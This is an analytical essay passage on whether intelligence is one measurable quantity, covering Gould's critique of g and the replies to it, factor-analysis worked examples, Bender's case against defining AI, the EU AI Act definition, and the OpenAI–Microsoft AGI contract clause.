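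The lower levels are less settled than the top. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a later version that combines Carroll's scheme with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, has about eight broad abilities in some accounts and sixteen in others. The 2025 definition of AGI that uses a well-educated adult as the standard takes its ten areas from this theory. Horn, though, rejected the top level altogether and considered g a statistical abstraction.

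Carroll defended g and thought it might reflect something biological that affects how quickly and efficiently a person processes information. But *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* collects several later passages in which he was less sure. In one, he wrote that it remained an open question whether a unitary g exists or is "merely a mathematical artifact".

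## Gould's case against one number, and the replies

Carroll's late doubt about g was that it might be only an artifact of the mathematics. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued this to a wide readership in 1981, with much more confidence, in *The Mismeasure of Man*. The revised edition (Gould, 1996) makes the best-known case against treating intelligence as one quantity. Gould had used factor analysis in his own early research and thought its mathematics was sound, but he objected to what psychologists concluded from it.

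Gould's book won the National Book Critics Circle award. Almost all newspapers and literary magazines that reviewed it praised it, while most reviewers in scientific journals were critical. In a retrospective review, *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The Mismeasure of Man*, Carroll (1995) found that the book's citations in the social sciences rose from 18 in 1982 to 62 in 1991. Carroll thought the book had misled many of its readers in the social sciences about factor analysis, and that earlier reviewers had barely discussed the point.

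### Four claims

Gould argues against the theory that intelligence is a single thing, that one number can rank everybody by it, that people are born with it, and that very little can change it. People who held this theory used the numbers to argue that the poor, women and some races were inferior by nature. In a 1994 essay reprinted in the revised edition, Gould argued that the theory fails if any one of its four claims is false.

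That is true of the social argument, but someone could accept some parts without the others. For example, they could believe that intelligence is a single rankable quantity and that good schools raise it a great deal. Only the claims that intelligence is a single thing and that it allows a single ranking bear on whether one number can express it.

Gould used an example about height to argue that an inborn trait isn't necessarily unchangeable. In his example, men in a prosperous American town average 5 feet 10 inches, and men in a village where food is short average 5 feet 6. Genetic differences account for about 95% of the variation in height within each place, but better food could still make the villagers as tall as the townsmen, or taller. So even if IQ were just as heritable, that wouldn't show that it can't be raised, or that a gap between two groups is genetic.

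Gould called himself agnostic about mental testing and did not attack it as such. In a passage that Carroll quotes, he wrote that the misuse of tests "is not inherent in the idea of testing itself". He admired Binet, who wanted to find children who needed help and refused to treat a low score as permanent. Gould thought later testers would have avoided most of the harm the book describes if they had followed Binet's principles.

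### Old science and its critics

Much of Gould's book is history. In the nineteenth century, the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton collected skulls and ranked races by average brain size. Henry Goddard brought Binet's scale to the United States and had his assistants test immigrants at Ellis Island, most of whom scored as "feeble-minded". Lewis Terman extended the scale to adults and wanted to test almost everyone, so that schools and employers could sort people by score. During the First World War, psychologists under Robert Yerkes tested about 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham used the results to rank European nationalities, and Gould linked that ranking to the 1924 law that cut immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

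Some reviewers questioned the relevance of Gould's book to current research. *When Gould meets Galton*, in the London Review of Books, called it "fine history" but said that, for modern debate, such old science was "better left undisturbed". Arthur Jensen, a Berkeley psychologist whom Gould had criticised in the book, defended both g and a large role for heredity. His review, *The Debunking of Scientific Fossils and Straw Persons* (1982), was much harsher. Jensen counted Gould's references and found that 71% dated from before 1950. He also called the book a "patent example" of its own thesis, that ideology biases supposedly objective science.

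Gould explained in the revised edition that he chose to focus on the founding arguments because later writers kept repeating their errors. That is a good reason to study Goddard, but Jensen still has a point. If Goddard was wrong about immigrants in 1913, that is not evidence against the test batteries of the 1990s, whose general factors agree almost perfectly with one another.

Critics have also checked two of Gould's historical cases in detail, and the argument over Morton's skulls has lasted longer. Morton first measured skulls by filling them with seed, and published the results in 1839. He later switched to lead shot, which was more consistent, and published new results in 1849. Gould compared the two sets and found that the average for Native American skulls rose by 2.2 cubic inches with shot. He estimated a rise of 1.8 for white skulls and 5.4 for African ones. Seed packs loosely,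 so a person who expects a small skull may fill it lightly without noticing. Gould inferred that Morton's expectations had influenced both the seed measurements and his choice of which skulls to include in each average.

In 2011 the anthropologist Jason Lewis and five colleagues remeasured 308 of the skulls. Their results differed significantly from Morton's in only seven cases, and the errors did not favour white people. Several newspapers and journals reported that the team had debunked Gould. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015), in *Gould on Morton, Redux*, replied that the team had tested the wrong thing, because it had checked Morton's shot measurements, which Gould had always said he trusted, rather than the seed measurements he suspected.

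Lewis's team attributed the seed results to seed's larger random errors and the small sample of African skulls. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by drawing random samples of 18, about the size of the African sample, from the Native American skulls that Morton had measured both ways. The chance of an average change above five cubic inches was far less than 1%, so random error alone probably doesn't account for the seed results. Unconscious bias remains possible but isn't established, because an unlucky selection of skulls might also have contributed.

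Kaplan and colleagues don't defend Gould's averages either. Morton took skulls where he could get them, and many of the groups he sorted them into were not biological populations. No way of averaging them, whether Morton's or Gould's, could show anything about the people of a whole continent. This seems right, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence is one quantity. Skull volume is one quantity, and the two sides disagree only over whether Morton measured and averaged it fairly. The dispute matters for Gould's broader thesis about bias in science, and for how far readers should trust his history.

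The other case is the Army Beta, a test of pictures, mazes and symbols for recruits who could not read English. One task was to draw the missing part of a picture, such as the horn of a phonograph. Gould argued that many recruits had never seen such objects, that the army rushed them through in poor conditions, and that the test could not have measured intelligence. He gave it to 53 of his Harvard students under better conditions. Thirty-one earned an A and 16 a B, but six got only a C.

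After publicly registering their plan, Russell Warne and colleagues (2019) re-examined the army's records and repeated Gould's exercise with a new group of college students. They concluded that Gould had mischaracterised the test in several ways. They judged that it was well designed for its time, measured intelligence a century ago and can still do so to some extent. Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019) brought such criticisms to a general audience.

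The Beta dispute bears more directly than the skull dispute on whether one number can measure intelligence, because it concerns the validity of a mental test. If Warne and colleagues are right, Gould loses his clearest example of a test that measured nothing useful. But psychologists judge whether a test measures intelligence largely by whether its scores agree with those of other mental tests and predict the same outcomes. The Beta could meet that standard whether one ability or many produced the agreement.

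### Reification

Gould's main argument against one number is in his chapter on factor analysis, and it doesn't depend on the history. He argues that psychologists made the error of reification, "our tendency to convert abstract concepts into entities". The average family in a town may have 1.9 children, but no actual family does. In Gould's view, psychologists calculated a similar abstraction from test scores and then looked for it as a thing in the brain that people inherit in different amounts.

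He illustrated the temptation with two analyses. The first used 14 bone measurements from each of 22 species of pelycosaur, a group of extinct reptiles. Large animals have large bones, so all the measurements correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 97.1% of the variance. Here the component plausibly represents body size.

The second was imaginary. Take five quantities over the past ten years: Gould's age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the average distance between galaxies. All of them rose, so every pair would correlate strongly, and the first component would take up nearly all the variance, just as in the reptiles. But it would correspond to no common cause. (One could call it "time", but the passage of years doesn't push up the price of cheese and move galaxies apart by any shared mechanism.)

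The percentage therefore doesn't show whether a component stands for something real. Gould concluded that g could count as real only if there were convincing evidence for it beyond the correlations. Such evidence exists for the reptiles, because anyone can see that some skeletons are bigger than others.

Gould's cheese example differs from intelligence testing because its correlations run across years, and any two things that grow over the same decade will correlate. A psychologist who tested children aged five to fifteen together would get the same artifact, since older children have both larger vocabularies and larger feet. Testers avoid this by comparing people of the same age, and the positive correlations among their test scores (the positive manifold) remain. So something about people needs explaining, which is not true of cheese and galaxies. But the example does show that the size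 of the first component can't be the explanation.

Gould offered two possible explanations for g. People might do well on most tests because they were born with more mental ability, or because they had good schools, enough food, books at home and loving parents. Either would produce a table of positive correlations. Carroll objected that these are not really rivals, since heredity and environment both affect how people turn out. He added that factor analysis "says absolutely nothing" about how much each contributes, which researchers have to find out by other means. On this point he supports Gould, since he concedes that the correlations alone don't show what causes them.

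Carroll denied, however, that factor analysts reify anything. They regard a factor as a latent trait, a property that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what people observe. Physicists use abstractions such as mass and gravity in the same way. Using a noun for a factor doesn't make it a physical object. The claim that a factor causes test scores is a hypothesis that later evidence may confirm or refute.

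Carroll and Gould therefore agree on the rule but disagree about whether psychologists have broken it. Jensen's complaint about "straw persons" concerns the same question. According to Quillette, he accused Gould of attacking positions that no intelligence researcher holds, among them biological determinism.

The charge is only partly fair. Spearman suggested that g was a kind of mental energy, available to the whole brain. The English psychologist Cyril Burt defined intelligence as an inborn, all-round ability. Jensen had argued in 1969 that genes accounted for most of the differences in IQ, and that special schooling for disadvantaged children had apparently failed to raise it. He didn't think IQ was fixed, but Gould's description was not wildly unfair to him. It does misdescribe Carroll, who wrote that "factorists" who think of factors as things "can be in error". The previous section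 made a weaker claim for IQ, that one number summarises much of a person's performance and predicts some of what the person does later. That claim doesn't require g to be a thing. Similarly, experimenters relied on air thermometers before the theory of gases gave temperature the kind of independent support that Gould demanded for g.

### Rotating the axes

Gould also made a more technical argument that there is no special reason to believe that g exists. He took it from Louis Thurstone, a University of Chicago psychologist whom he called the "exterminating angel" of Spearman's g. In the 1930s, Thurstone developed a rival way of analysing mental tests.

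In this argument, components are like directions on a map. A walker who is 3 km east and 3 km north of a village is also about 4.2 km north-east and 0 km north-west of it. Both descriptions give the same location, and neither set of directions is more real than the other.

In the four-test example from the previous section, the first two components are "overall level" and "verbal minus arithmetical". A test's correlations with these components, called its loadings, are its coordinates on the map. Turning both axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates for vocabulary from 0.84 and 0.45 to (0.84 + 0.45) ÷ √2 = 0.91 and (0.84 − 0.45) ÷ √2 = 0.28.

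| | Overall level | Verbal minus arithmetical | Verbal axis, after turning | Arithmetical axis, after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Reading | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Addition | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Fractions | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Share of total variance | 70% | 20% | 45% | 45% |

Before the turn there was a dominant general component and a minor contrast. Afterwards there are two equal components, one mostly verbal and the other mostly arithmetical, and neither is general. Both pairs account for 90% of the variance, and no information is lost. Both also imply the same correlation between vocabulary and addition, about 0.5. The calculation is 0.84 × 0.84 − 0.45 × 0.45 on the original axes and 0.91 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.91 on the turned ones.

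Gould concluded that g cannot have "inherent reality" if it appears under one choice of axes and disappears under another that is just as good. He applied the same reasoning to Thurstone, who had replaced g with about seven "primary mental abilities" and believed these were the mind's true dimensions. Rotating the axes again would make these abilities disappear too, so the argument does not support replacing one intelligence with several.

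The argument works against inferring a cause directly from the first component, but it doesn't affect the use of a single number as a summary. Rotating the axes loses no information only if both numbers are kept. The best single number is still overall level, which accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 45% for either rotated axis.

The rotation argument also proves more than Gould wanted, because the same 45-degree turn would work on his reptiles. The first component accounts for 97.1% of the variance and the second for at most 2.9%, so turning them would produce two axes with about 49 or 50% each. The "size" component would disappear from the analysis, but the big reptiles would still be big. Since rotation can remove a component that reflects something as real as size, removing g in the same way is no evidence that g is unreal. Both cases need independent evidence, which was Gould's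 point about reification, and the rotation argument adds little to that point.

### How the general factor returns

Carroll first replies that turning the axes as a pair keeps them at 90 degrees, which amounts to assuming that verbal and arithmetical ability are unrelated. Thurstone's rule for placing axes, called simple structure, was that each test should load strongly on a few factors and close to zero on the rest. The turned axes don't quite satisfy this rule, because each test still has a loading of 0.28 on the axis for the other ability.

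If the angle between the axes can vary, one axis can run through the two verbal tests and the other through the two arithmetical ones. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8, so each must load at √0.8, or 0.89, on a verbal factor that accounts for their whole correlation. The same is true of the arithmetical tests on their own factor. Each test then loads at zero on the other factor, as Thurstone wanted.

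A verbal test and an arithmetical test still correlate at 0.5, and only a correlation between the two factors can now account for this. That correlation multiplied by 0.89 × 0.89, or about 0.8, must equal 0.5, so it is about 0.63. On the map, the axes are about 51 degrees apart.

Just as a factor can explain why two tests correlate, a second-level factor can explain why two abilities correlate at 0.63. Suppose that it affects both abilities equally. It then accounts for 62.5% of the variance in each ability. Since each ability accounts for 80% of the variance in its tests, the second-level factor accounts for 0.625 × 0.8, or 50%, of the variance in every test. Another 30% belongs to the particular ability and 20% to the single test. This is the three-part model from the previous section, so the method that was supposed to eliminate the general factor has produced it again. John Schmid and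 John Leiman published a general procedure for this calculation in 1957, and Carroll complained that Gould, writing a quarter of a century later, ignored it.

Gould knew that Thurstone had come to accept a second-level g, but he gave two reasons for not being impressed. One was that such a g usually accounts for only a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. He was wrong about this. Carroll estimated that a general factor typically accounts for about half of the variance that a test shares with other tests, and in the UK Biobank study it accounted for 40% of all the variance.

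Gould's better argument was that a second-level g is only "a fancier way of acknowledging" that nearly all mental tests correlate positively (the positive manifold). Carroll replied that the geometry doesn't force the axes to lean towards each other. If verbal and arithmetical tests had been unrelated, the best axes would have been at 90 degrees, and there would have been no second-level factor. So the general factor is a discovery about people's scores, but it is the same discovery as the positive manifold, which Gould never denied.

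Thurstone's results show how much the data matter. In 1938 he tested university students and found that his primary abilities were mostly uncorrelated. Carroll attributes this partly to Thurstone's methods, which he was still developing. Another likely reason is that universities select their students, which restricts the range of ability. Three years later Thurstone and his wife, Thelma, tested eighth-graders, a much less selected group. This time the abilities correlated, and Thurstone accepted a general factor above them.

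Carroll also thought Gould was wrong to treat all positions of the axes as equally good. He compared the problem to finding two numbers whose product is 48. The answer might be 3 and 16, or 1 and 48, and the product alone gives no reason to prefer either. A rule such as simple structure adds information that favours one answer. By the late 1970s, statisticians had gone further with confirmatory factor analysis, in which a researcher specifies a model in advance and checks whether it fits. A model with separate, unrelated verbal and arithmetical abilities predicts a correlation of 0 between vocabulary and addition, so a correlation of 0.5 rules it out.

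This improves on the analysis Gould described, but it has limits. A model with two correlated abilities and no g fits the four-test table perfectly. So does a model with a general factor and two narrower ones, because it only redescribes the 0.63 correlation between the two abilities in the first model. No test of fit can therefore distinguish them. With more kinds of test, the models can fit differently, but a good fit still doesn't show what causes the correlations, as the English psychologist Godfrey Thomson had argued as early as 1916. Carroll accepted this, writing that if researchers find a general factor in a set of scores, there is reason to believe that it exists in the data, "however it may eventually be interpreted".

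He added two cautions. A general factor from mostly verbal tests will lean towards verbal ability, so a good estimate needs a varied battery. Psychologists were also still arguing over whether g is one indivisible trait or a combination of several. The Minnesota and Dutch studies have since done a lot to answer the first, at least for the usual kinds of mental test, but they don't address the second.

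In his 1994 essay, Gould called factor analysis the "key and only rationale" for g. Carroll answered that IQ tests would exist even if nobody had invented factor analysis, and history supports him. Binet built his scale without it. A plain total of marks also predicts school results well, so the predictive case for a single score would stand even if Gould's criticism of factor analysis were completely right.

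### Ranking

The other fallacy Gould names in his introduction is ranking, the "propensity for ordering complex variation as a gradual ascending scale". It depends on reification, because we can rank people in a single order only if there is a single thing to rank them by.

If one person scores 115 on both verbal tests in the example and 85 on both arithmetic tests, and another scores 95 on all four, the first person gets 100 on the first component and the second gets 94. The calculation is correct, but the second person is much better at arithmetic. No fact about the two people makes either more intelligent overall until someone decides how much each ability counts. The first component uses the weights that capture the most variance, which is a sensible statistical rule but not a judgment about which abilities matter.

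Carroll complained that Gould never explained what is wrong with ranking people. He argued that all sciences classify, and that measuring things by length or weight puts them in order. Carroll agreed that ranking becomes objectionable when people treat a higher measurement as a sign of greater worth, but he thought Gould confused that judgment with measurement itself.

He also argued that an ability can have a proper scale, citing a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. The model rates people's ability and tasks' difficulty on the same scale. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), where e is about 2.72. Someone with an ability of 1 therefore has an 88% chance at a task of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.72 on every task, so equal steps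 on the scale have a definite meaning, unlike equal steps in IQ.

This answers a critic who says that nobody can measure an ability, but it doesn't answer Gould, because the model assumes that every task on the line draws on the same ability. The model may work well for vocabulary questions alone, or for fractions alone. Testers can check whether a mixture of the two still behaves as one scale, and with correlations like those in the four-test example, it would not. People who are good with words would do better on the vocabulary questions, and worse on the fractions, than a single ability score predicts.

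Gould also overstated how committed most psychologists were to a single ranking by the time he wrote. Researchers using factor analysis had arrived at very different theories, from Spearman's one general factor to the more than one hundred separate abilities J. P. Guilford proposed.

Gould valued tests for what they showed about separate abilities. He wrote that tests of the IQ type had helped to diagnose his son's learning disability. The overall IQ meant nothing to him because it averaged some very high scores with some very low ones, but the pattern of low scores identified where the boy needed help.

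## The case for doing without the word

Gould wanted testers to look at separate abilities instead of adding them up, but he did not object to the word "intelligence". Some writers on AI go further and think that the long search for a definition has failed, and that people should drop it and talk about something else.

### Bender's argument

Bender wrote the entry on artificial intelligence for an Oxford encyclopedia of science, technology and society, and deliberately left out a definition. One reason is that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, even in the 1956 Dartmouth plan, which combined programming languages, the theory of computational complexity and artificial neurons. People also keep using the term in new ways, so a definition that fits now may not fit in a few years.

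Bender also expects general definitions to fail because anyone who defines AI without reference to a particular technology has to appeal to human intelligence, or to some vague likeness to people, and then has to choose between the "some task" and "every task" readings. Citing Gould, she considers human intelligence itself an ill-defined concept that is based on race science and on the idea that a single number can represent a person's cognitive abilities.

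Bender still thinks that a discussion of AI risks incoherence without a working definition for its own purposes, and that the definition should concern the specific technology under discussion. The rest of her entry describes what people do with the idea of AI, such as avoiding responsibility. In September 2025, for example, Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions require judgement, as is likely, the people elected to make them are shirking their duty.

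The history of the field partly supports her. During the "AI winters", when funders lost interest because researchers had promised too much, work on language, images and planning continued, often without the AI label. So researchers can do much of what people now call AI research without using the word.

### Naming the technology

The online guide *The term AI has a clear meaning*, from AI Myths, rejects the claim in its title and shows how Bender's advice works in practice. A company called Predictim offered to screen babysitters with "advanced artificial intelligence", which scored candidates for risks such as bullying and bad attitude. In plainer terms, Predictim used error-prone software to scan candidates' social media posts and pictures and judge their characters. Unlike the company's wording, this description lets a parent see what might go wrong.

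The guide also reports that two of the Dartmouth participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, disliked the name "artificial intelligence" and preferred "complex information processing". They kept using their own term for some years. That term would have been harder to promote, and it is no more precise, since a payroll program also processes complex information.

Naming the technology works well for products like Predictim's, which do one thing, but less well for Astra. "Language model" is an accurate name for Astra, but also for models from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page. The name describes how developers built a system, while an employer or a regulator usually wants to know what it can do. Bender would probably tell them to test it rigorously for the job they have in mind, as she recommends for all such systems. This helps an employer with one job to fill, but not someone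 who wants to know how many different jobs the system could do.

### Generality instead of intelligence

A milder proposal is to drop the word but keep measuring. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should measure how widely and reliably a system performs, which they call its generality. They identify three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: that a system should do well on many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains performance. They think only the first is necessary.

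They illustrate this with three engineers, each of whom builds a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports and succeeds. Another concentrates on handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The last looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But they only stipulate that the demands are incompatible. If balance and quick reactions helped in all three sports, it would make sense to look for what the sports share.

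Their evidence is that models' scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles followed a different pattern from their ratings on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. The scores also poorly predicted performance on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. This is a reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but it is weaker evidence against the concept of intelligence, because Chollet did not design the puzzles to predict which answers people like.

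To measure generality, Dhar and colleagues order tasks by difficulty and record the share that a system solves at each level. They expect a general system to solve nearly everything up to some level and little beyond it, and a specialised one to have scattered successes. They capture the difference with the spread S of the successes:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks solved at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the solved tasks. Generality is 1/S, so a system with a smaller spread S is more general.

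Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level. System A solves everything up to 4, so h̄ is 2, S² is 4³ ÷ 12 = 5.3, and 1/S is 0.43. The table compares A with two other systems.

| System | What it solves | Share of all tasks | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 4 | 40% | 0.43 |
| B | Half the tasks at each level up to 8 | 40% | 0.22 |
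| C | Everything up to difficulty 8 | 80% | 0.15 |

The measure separates A from B, as intended. But it gives C the lowest generality of the three, even though C solves everything A and B solve and a lot more. It therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with the same average success, as Dhar and colleagues do when they introduce it. Elsewhere in the paper, they define generality as average success itself, which makes C the most general. Both definitions require someone to choose the tasks, and the spread also requires someone to rate each task's difficulty.

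Dhar and colleagues have a good argument for testing on many tasks. They prove that with n tasks, the margin of error in predicting future performance shrinks by a factor of about √n, so 25 tasks give a margin about a fifth as wide as one task does. The result applies only to new tasks from the same source as the old ones, and people who ask whether a system is general often have other kinds of tasks in mind.

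### The European Union's definition

Lawmakers have to define AI before researchers agree on what intelligence is. An early European Union white paper described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, and a Dutch group, the Alliance on Artificial Intelligence, objected that this covers every piece of software ever written. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, more carefully defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. This definition uses the word "intelligence" only in the term being defined.

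"Autonomy" excludes very little. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count a system as having some autonomy if it produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. Read literally, this includes a calculator that is given 7 × 8 and displays 56. Adaptation is optional. So the definition depends almost entirely on "infers". In *Recital 12* of the Act, the lawmakers explain that inference goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and that the definition should exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. The Commission gives examples:

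| System | AI system? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on labelled emails | Yes | It learns from data |
| Early expert system for medical diagnosis | Yes | It reasons from knowledge that experts encoded |
| Database search, ordinary spreadsheet | No | It follows fixed instructions |
| Chess program that searches ahead using set rules | No | It applies predefined rules without learning from data |
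| Forecast that repeats last week's average temperature | No | A basic statistical rule performs as well |

This excludes most ordinary software, and it sorts the report's four cases better than either of Bender's readings does. It includes Astra and excludes the calculator and the nurse, who isn't a machine. It includes the chess program if the program learned from games but not if people wrote its rules, even if the two versions play equally well.

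The borders of the definition are less convincing. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a lawyers' commentary on the draft, found no obvious logic in which examples were included and which were excluded. The final version has the same problem. It includes the expert system and excludes the chess program, although people wrote the rules of both and the Commission itself lists "searching" among the operations that AI systems may use to reason. The Commission says that programs like the chess one may lack adaptability, but the Act doesn't require it.

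Two of the European Commission's other grounds for excluding systems resemble older mistakes. The Commission suggests that a system may be mere data processing if people have used its method for many years. This repeats the AI effect, since a technique could stop counting as AI because it is old. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Taken literally, that would exempt a badly made neural network that did no better than predicting the average. The Commission also says that some self-adjusting software doesn't count because it does not adjust its decisions "in an intelligent way", an explanation that relies on the word the lawmakers avoided.

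These flaws do limited damage because a rough definition is good enough when the decisions that matter come later and depend on what a system is for. Under the Act, being an AI system is only the first condition for regulation. The Act then prohibits certain practices and imposes duties on certain high-risk uses, and the Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will have no obligations. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, the Commission says it will update them as practical experience accumulates.

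### AGI in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had a harder problem, because a great deal of money depended on whether AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, AGI would have arrived only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, the systems also had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

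This does not work as a definition of intelligence. Notes from the Circus objects that profit is a fact about a firm, which could earn $100 billion from a product nobody would call a mind. It makes more sense as a contract term, because accountants can add up profits and the investors mainly wanted to know when they would get their return. But the reported wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would still have had to forecast sales.

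The October 2025 terms introduced the panel of experts. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to Scientific American, its rights to models, including "post-AGI" ones, ran through 2032. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed.

They changed the agreement two months later. Microsoft (2026) published the current terms on 27 April. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) reports that the share is 20% and that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether AGI has arrived before working out what it is owed.

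This is a good example for Bender's side. Two companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake tried a profit threshold and then a panel, and in the end chose dates and a cap, which don't depend on a definition. However, the new terms don't do the same job as the old ones. The original clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights if the technology became powerful enough, whereas a date arrives whether or not the technology has advanced.

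OpenAI kept using the word for other purposes, and Brockman announced the "AGI era" 129 days after the contract changed. Tech Trenches noted in *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) that the launch materials had no score for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A high score would have been more relevant to the Charter's definition than scores on puzzles and mathematics, though it would not have proved that Astra met the definition, because the tasks are much shorter than whole jobs.

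### Poor definitions and tainted words

One reply to Bender is that sciences often start with poor definitions. People studied heat for a long time with only a vague idea of "hot", and Boring offered his definition of intelligence as a starting point. So vagueness is no reason to abandon a concept, but this reply is weaker against Bender's complaint that people keep changing what the term means for their own ends. Regnault could check whether his thermometers agreed, whatever anyone called the quantity they measured. Companies also gain from calling a product AI or AGI, whereas no thermometer maker stood to gain by redefining "hot".

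Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, would answer by defending the older meaning. They say AGI originally meant flexible, robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and kept that meaning for years until others weakened it to high benchmark scores or economic usefulness. They are right that generality was part of the idea from early on, so Dhar and colleagues are partly returning to that idea. But OpenAI has used its economic definition since 2018, so the two meanings have coexisted for at least eight years, and researchers can't make a company give up the definition it prefers.

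The word's link to race science, which Bender raises, is by itself a weak reason to give up the concept. Goddard and Brigham did use mental tests to rank peoples, but Binet had no such purpose, and people called one another intelligent long before there were tests. A word's history also doesn't determine what it means now. Wang's definition, for example, is based on adaptation and involves neither a single number nor a ranking of groups. Gould's argument doesn't support dropping the word either, since a person can reject a single score and still believe in a family of intelligent abilities.

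Getting others to adopt the clean meaning is harder. Bender discusses a proposal by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues to reclaim AI as a tool for studying the mind. Researchers would build computer models of thinking without mistaking the models for minds. Bender sees value in this but doubts it can succeed while companies advertise their products as matching or exceeding people. A technical community can agree to use a word carefully, as biologists did with "fish", but the public will still hear it from advertisers.

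### Moving the problem

The strongest objection is that dropping "intelligence" only moves the problem to whichever word replaces it. The usual substitute is "capability", which Bender also distrusts. She points out that claims about a system's capabilities extrapolate from its performance on a finite set of test questions, and thinks they lack support without a theory of how the system gets its answers. This is the old question of construct validity, and it applies to "mathematical capability" as much as to mathematical intelligence.

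"Generality" is ambiguous too. Bender distinguishes three meanings that researchers give it: a system works on new data of the kind it learned from, an algorithm can be used for many tasks after separate training on each, or a machine learns as flexibly as people do. She objects mainly to pursuing the third, because researchers took the size of a dataset or the variety of a benchmark as evidence for it and then made unsupported claims about "understanding". LeCun's substitute for AGI still depended on human tasks.

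This objection shows that a new word won't make measurement easy, but not that the substitutes are useless. Courts can argue about whether a program "infers" by looking at how its developers built it, but they would have no similar starting point for arguing about whether it is intelligent. "Generality" may also mislead people less, because people don't assume that a general system is wise or conscious. But the substitutes can't tell us how far a system's success on some tasks predicts its success on others, which is the question that made people want the word "intelligence".

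One could also keep the word but give up the ranking. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings fit, even roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. On this view, even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, and such errors alone don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An excellent IQ test score also doesn't justify assumptions about how the system will do on other tasks.

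## Does a general factor show a single cause?

Whether it makes sense to rank people on one scale depends partly on why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If a single cause explains this pattern, an overall score measures that cause, well or badly. If there are many separate causes, an overall score is an average, and someone has to decide what to include in it. Gould accused psychologists of mistaking a statistic for a real thing, and Carroll replied that a common cause is a hypothesis that evidence can test. The hypothesis is hard to test because several quite different mechanisms would produce the same scores.

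### Two meanings of g

Psychologists use g in two senses. In the statistical sense, g is a general factor that summarizes how strongly scores on different tests correlate. In the causal sense, g is a property of each person that makes them do well or badly on all the tests. As van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) point out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, the statistical g is well established, but the causal g is much more controversial.

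*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the disagreement as one about the direction of causation. If g causes test scores, it resembles temperature, which makes the mercury rise. If g is a consequence of the scores, it resembles socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from things like income and education. A pay rise improves a person's status on such an index, but the index has no effect on pay.

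Correlations between test scores describe differences between people, so they aren't direct evidence about what goes on inside any one person. In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no g in the statistical sense, because there would be nobody left to differ from. They add that someone who knows more words than most people is probably also better than most at rotating shapes in their head, but doesn't necessarily use the same ability for both. Jensen, a defender of g, thought it reflected something that affects all mental processes, such as the speed of mental operations, and agreed that it isn't itself a process like memory or perception.

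### Why a general factor always appears

When every test correlates positively with every other, the first principal component must have positive loadings on all of them, whatever the cause. To get the variance of a weighted sum, multiply the two weights and the correlation for each pair of tests, then add up the results. A pair whose weights have opposite signs lowers the total. Making the negative weights positive turns each of these subtractions into an addition and changes nothing else. The first principal component has the largest possible variance, so its weights must all have the same sign. In the earlier example with two verbal and two arithmetic tests, changing the weights from ½, ½, −½, −½ to ½ for each test raises the variance from 0.8 to 2.8. No weight can be zero either, since adding a little of a test that correlates positively with all the others also raises the variance.

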